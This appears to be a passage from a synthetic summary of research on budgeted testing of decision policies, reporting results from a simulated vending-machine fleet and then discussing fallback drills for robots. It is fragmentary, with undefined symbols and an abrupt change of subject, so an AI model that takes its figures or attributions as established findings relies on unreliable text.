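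A designer can set a budget for testing in advance. In the paper's procedure, the operator regularly tests other actions on a sample of machines, up to a budget computed in the current simulator. A budget of $C$ points at each of $k$ reviews keeps $d$ below $f + kC/p_{\min}$, so a small budget allows only a small chance of detection.

Parikh and colleagues compared such tests with other strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The best strategy depended mostly on how much a mistake reduced the reward. When unsold goods kept for several days, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When goods spoiled quickly and demand rose at many machines but the sales data didn't show it, budgeted tests raised the total reward by a median of 72%. Updating the model from ordinary data, using knowledge of the possible kinds of demand, raised it by 51%, and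 Thompson sampling, which keeps experimenting on every machine, raised it by 50%.

In the worlds where mistakes were expensive but nothing had changed, the budgeted tests usually did about 2% worse than updating from ordinary data. Thompson sampling did 87% to 96% worse than the original policy. The simulator was useful for deciding whether a test was worth running and estimating its cost, but choosing the machines at random worked about as well as using the simulator to choose them.

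A switching scheme can be tested in a similar way with a drill, in which the fallback takes over on a few ordinary trips so that the designers can check how it performs. A false alarm serves as an unplanned drill. It lowers return, but it also provides evidence of what the fallback's actions now lead to, which the base policy's own trips can't provide. This evidence comes only from good runs, though, so a fallback that brings the robot home safely with a clean lens and sound brakes may still fail when the brakes have worn out.
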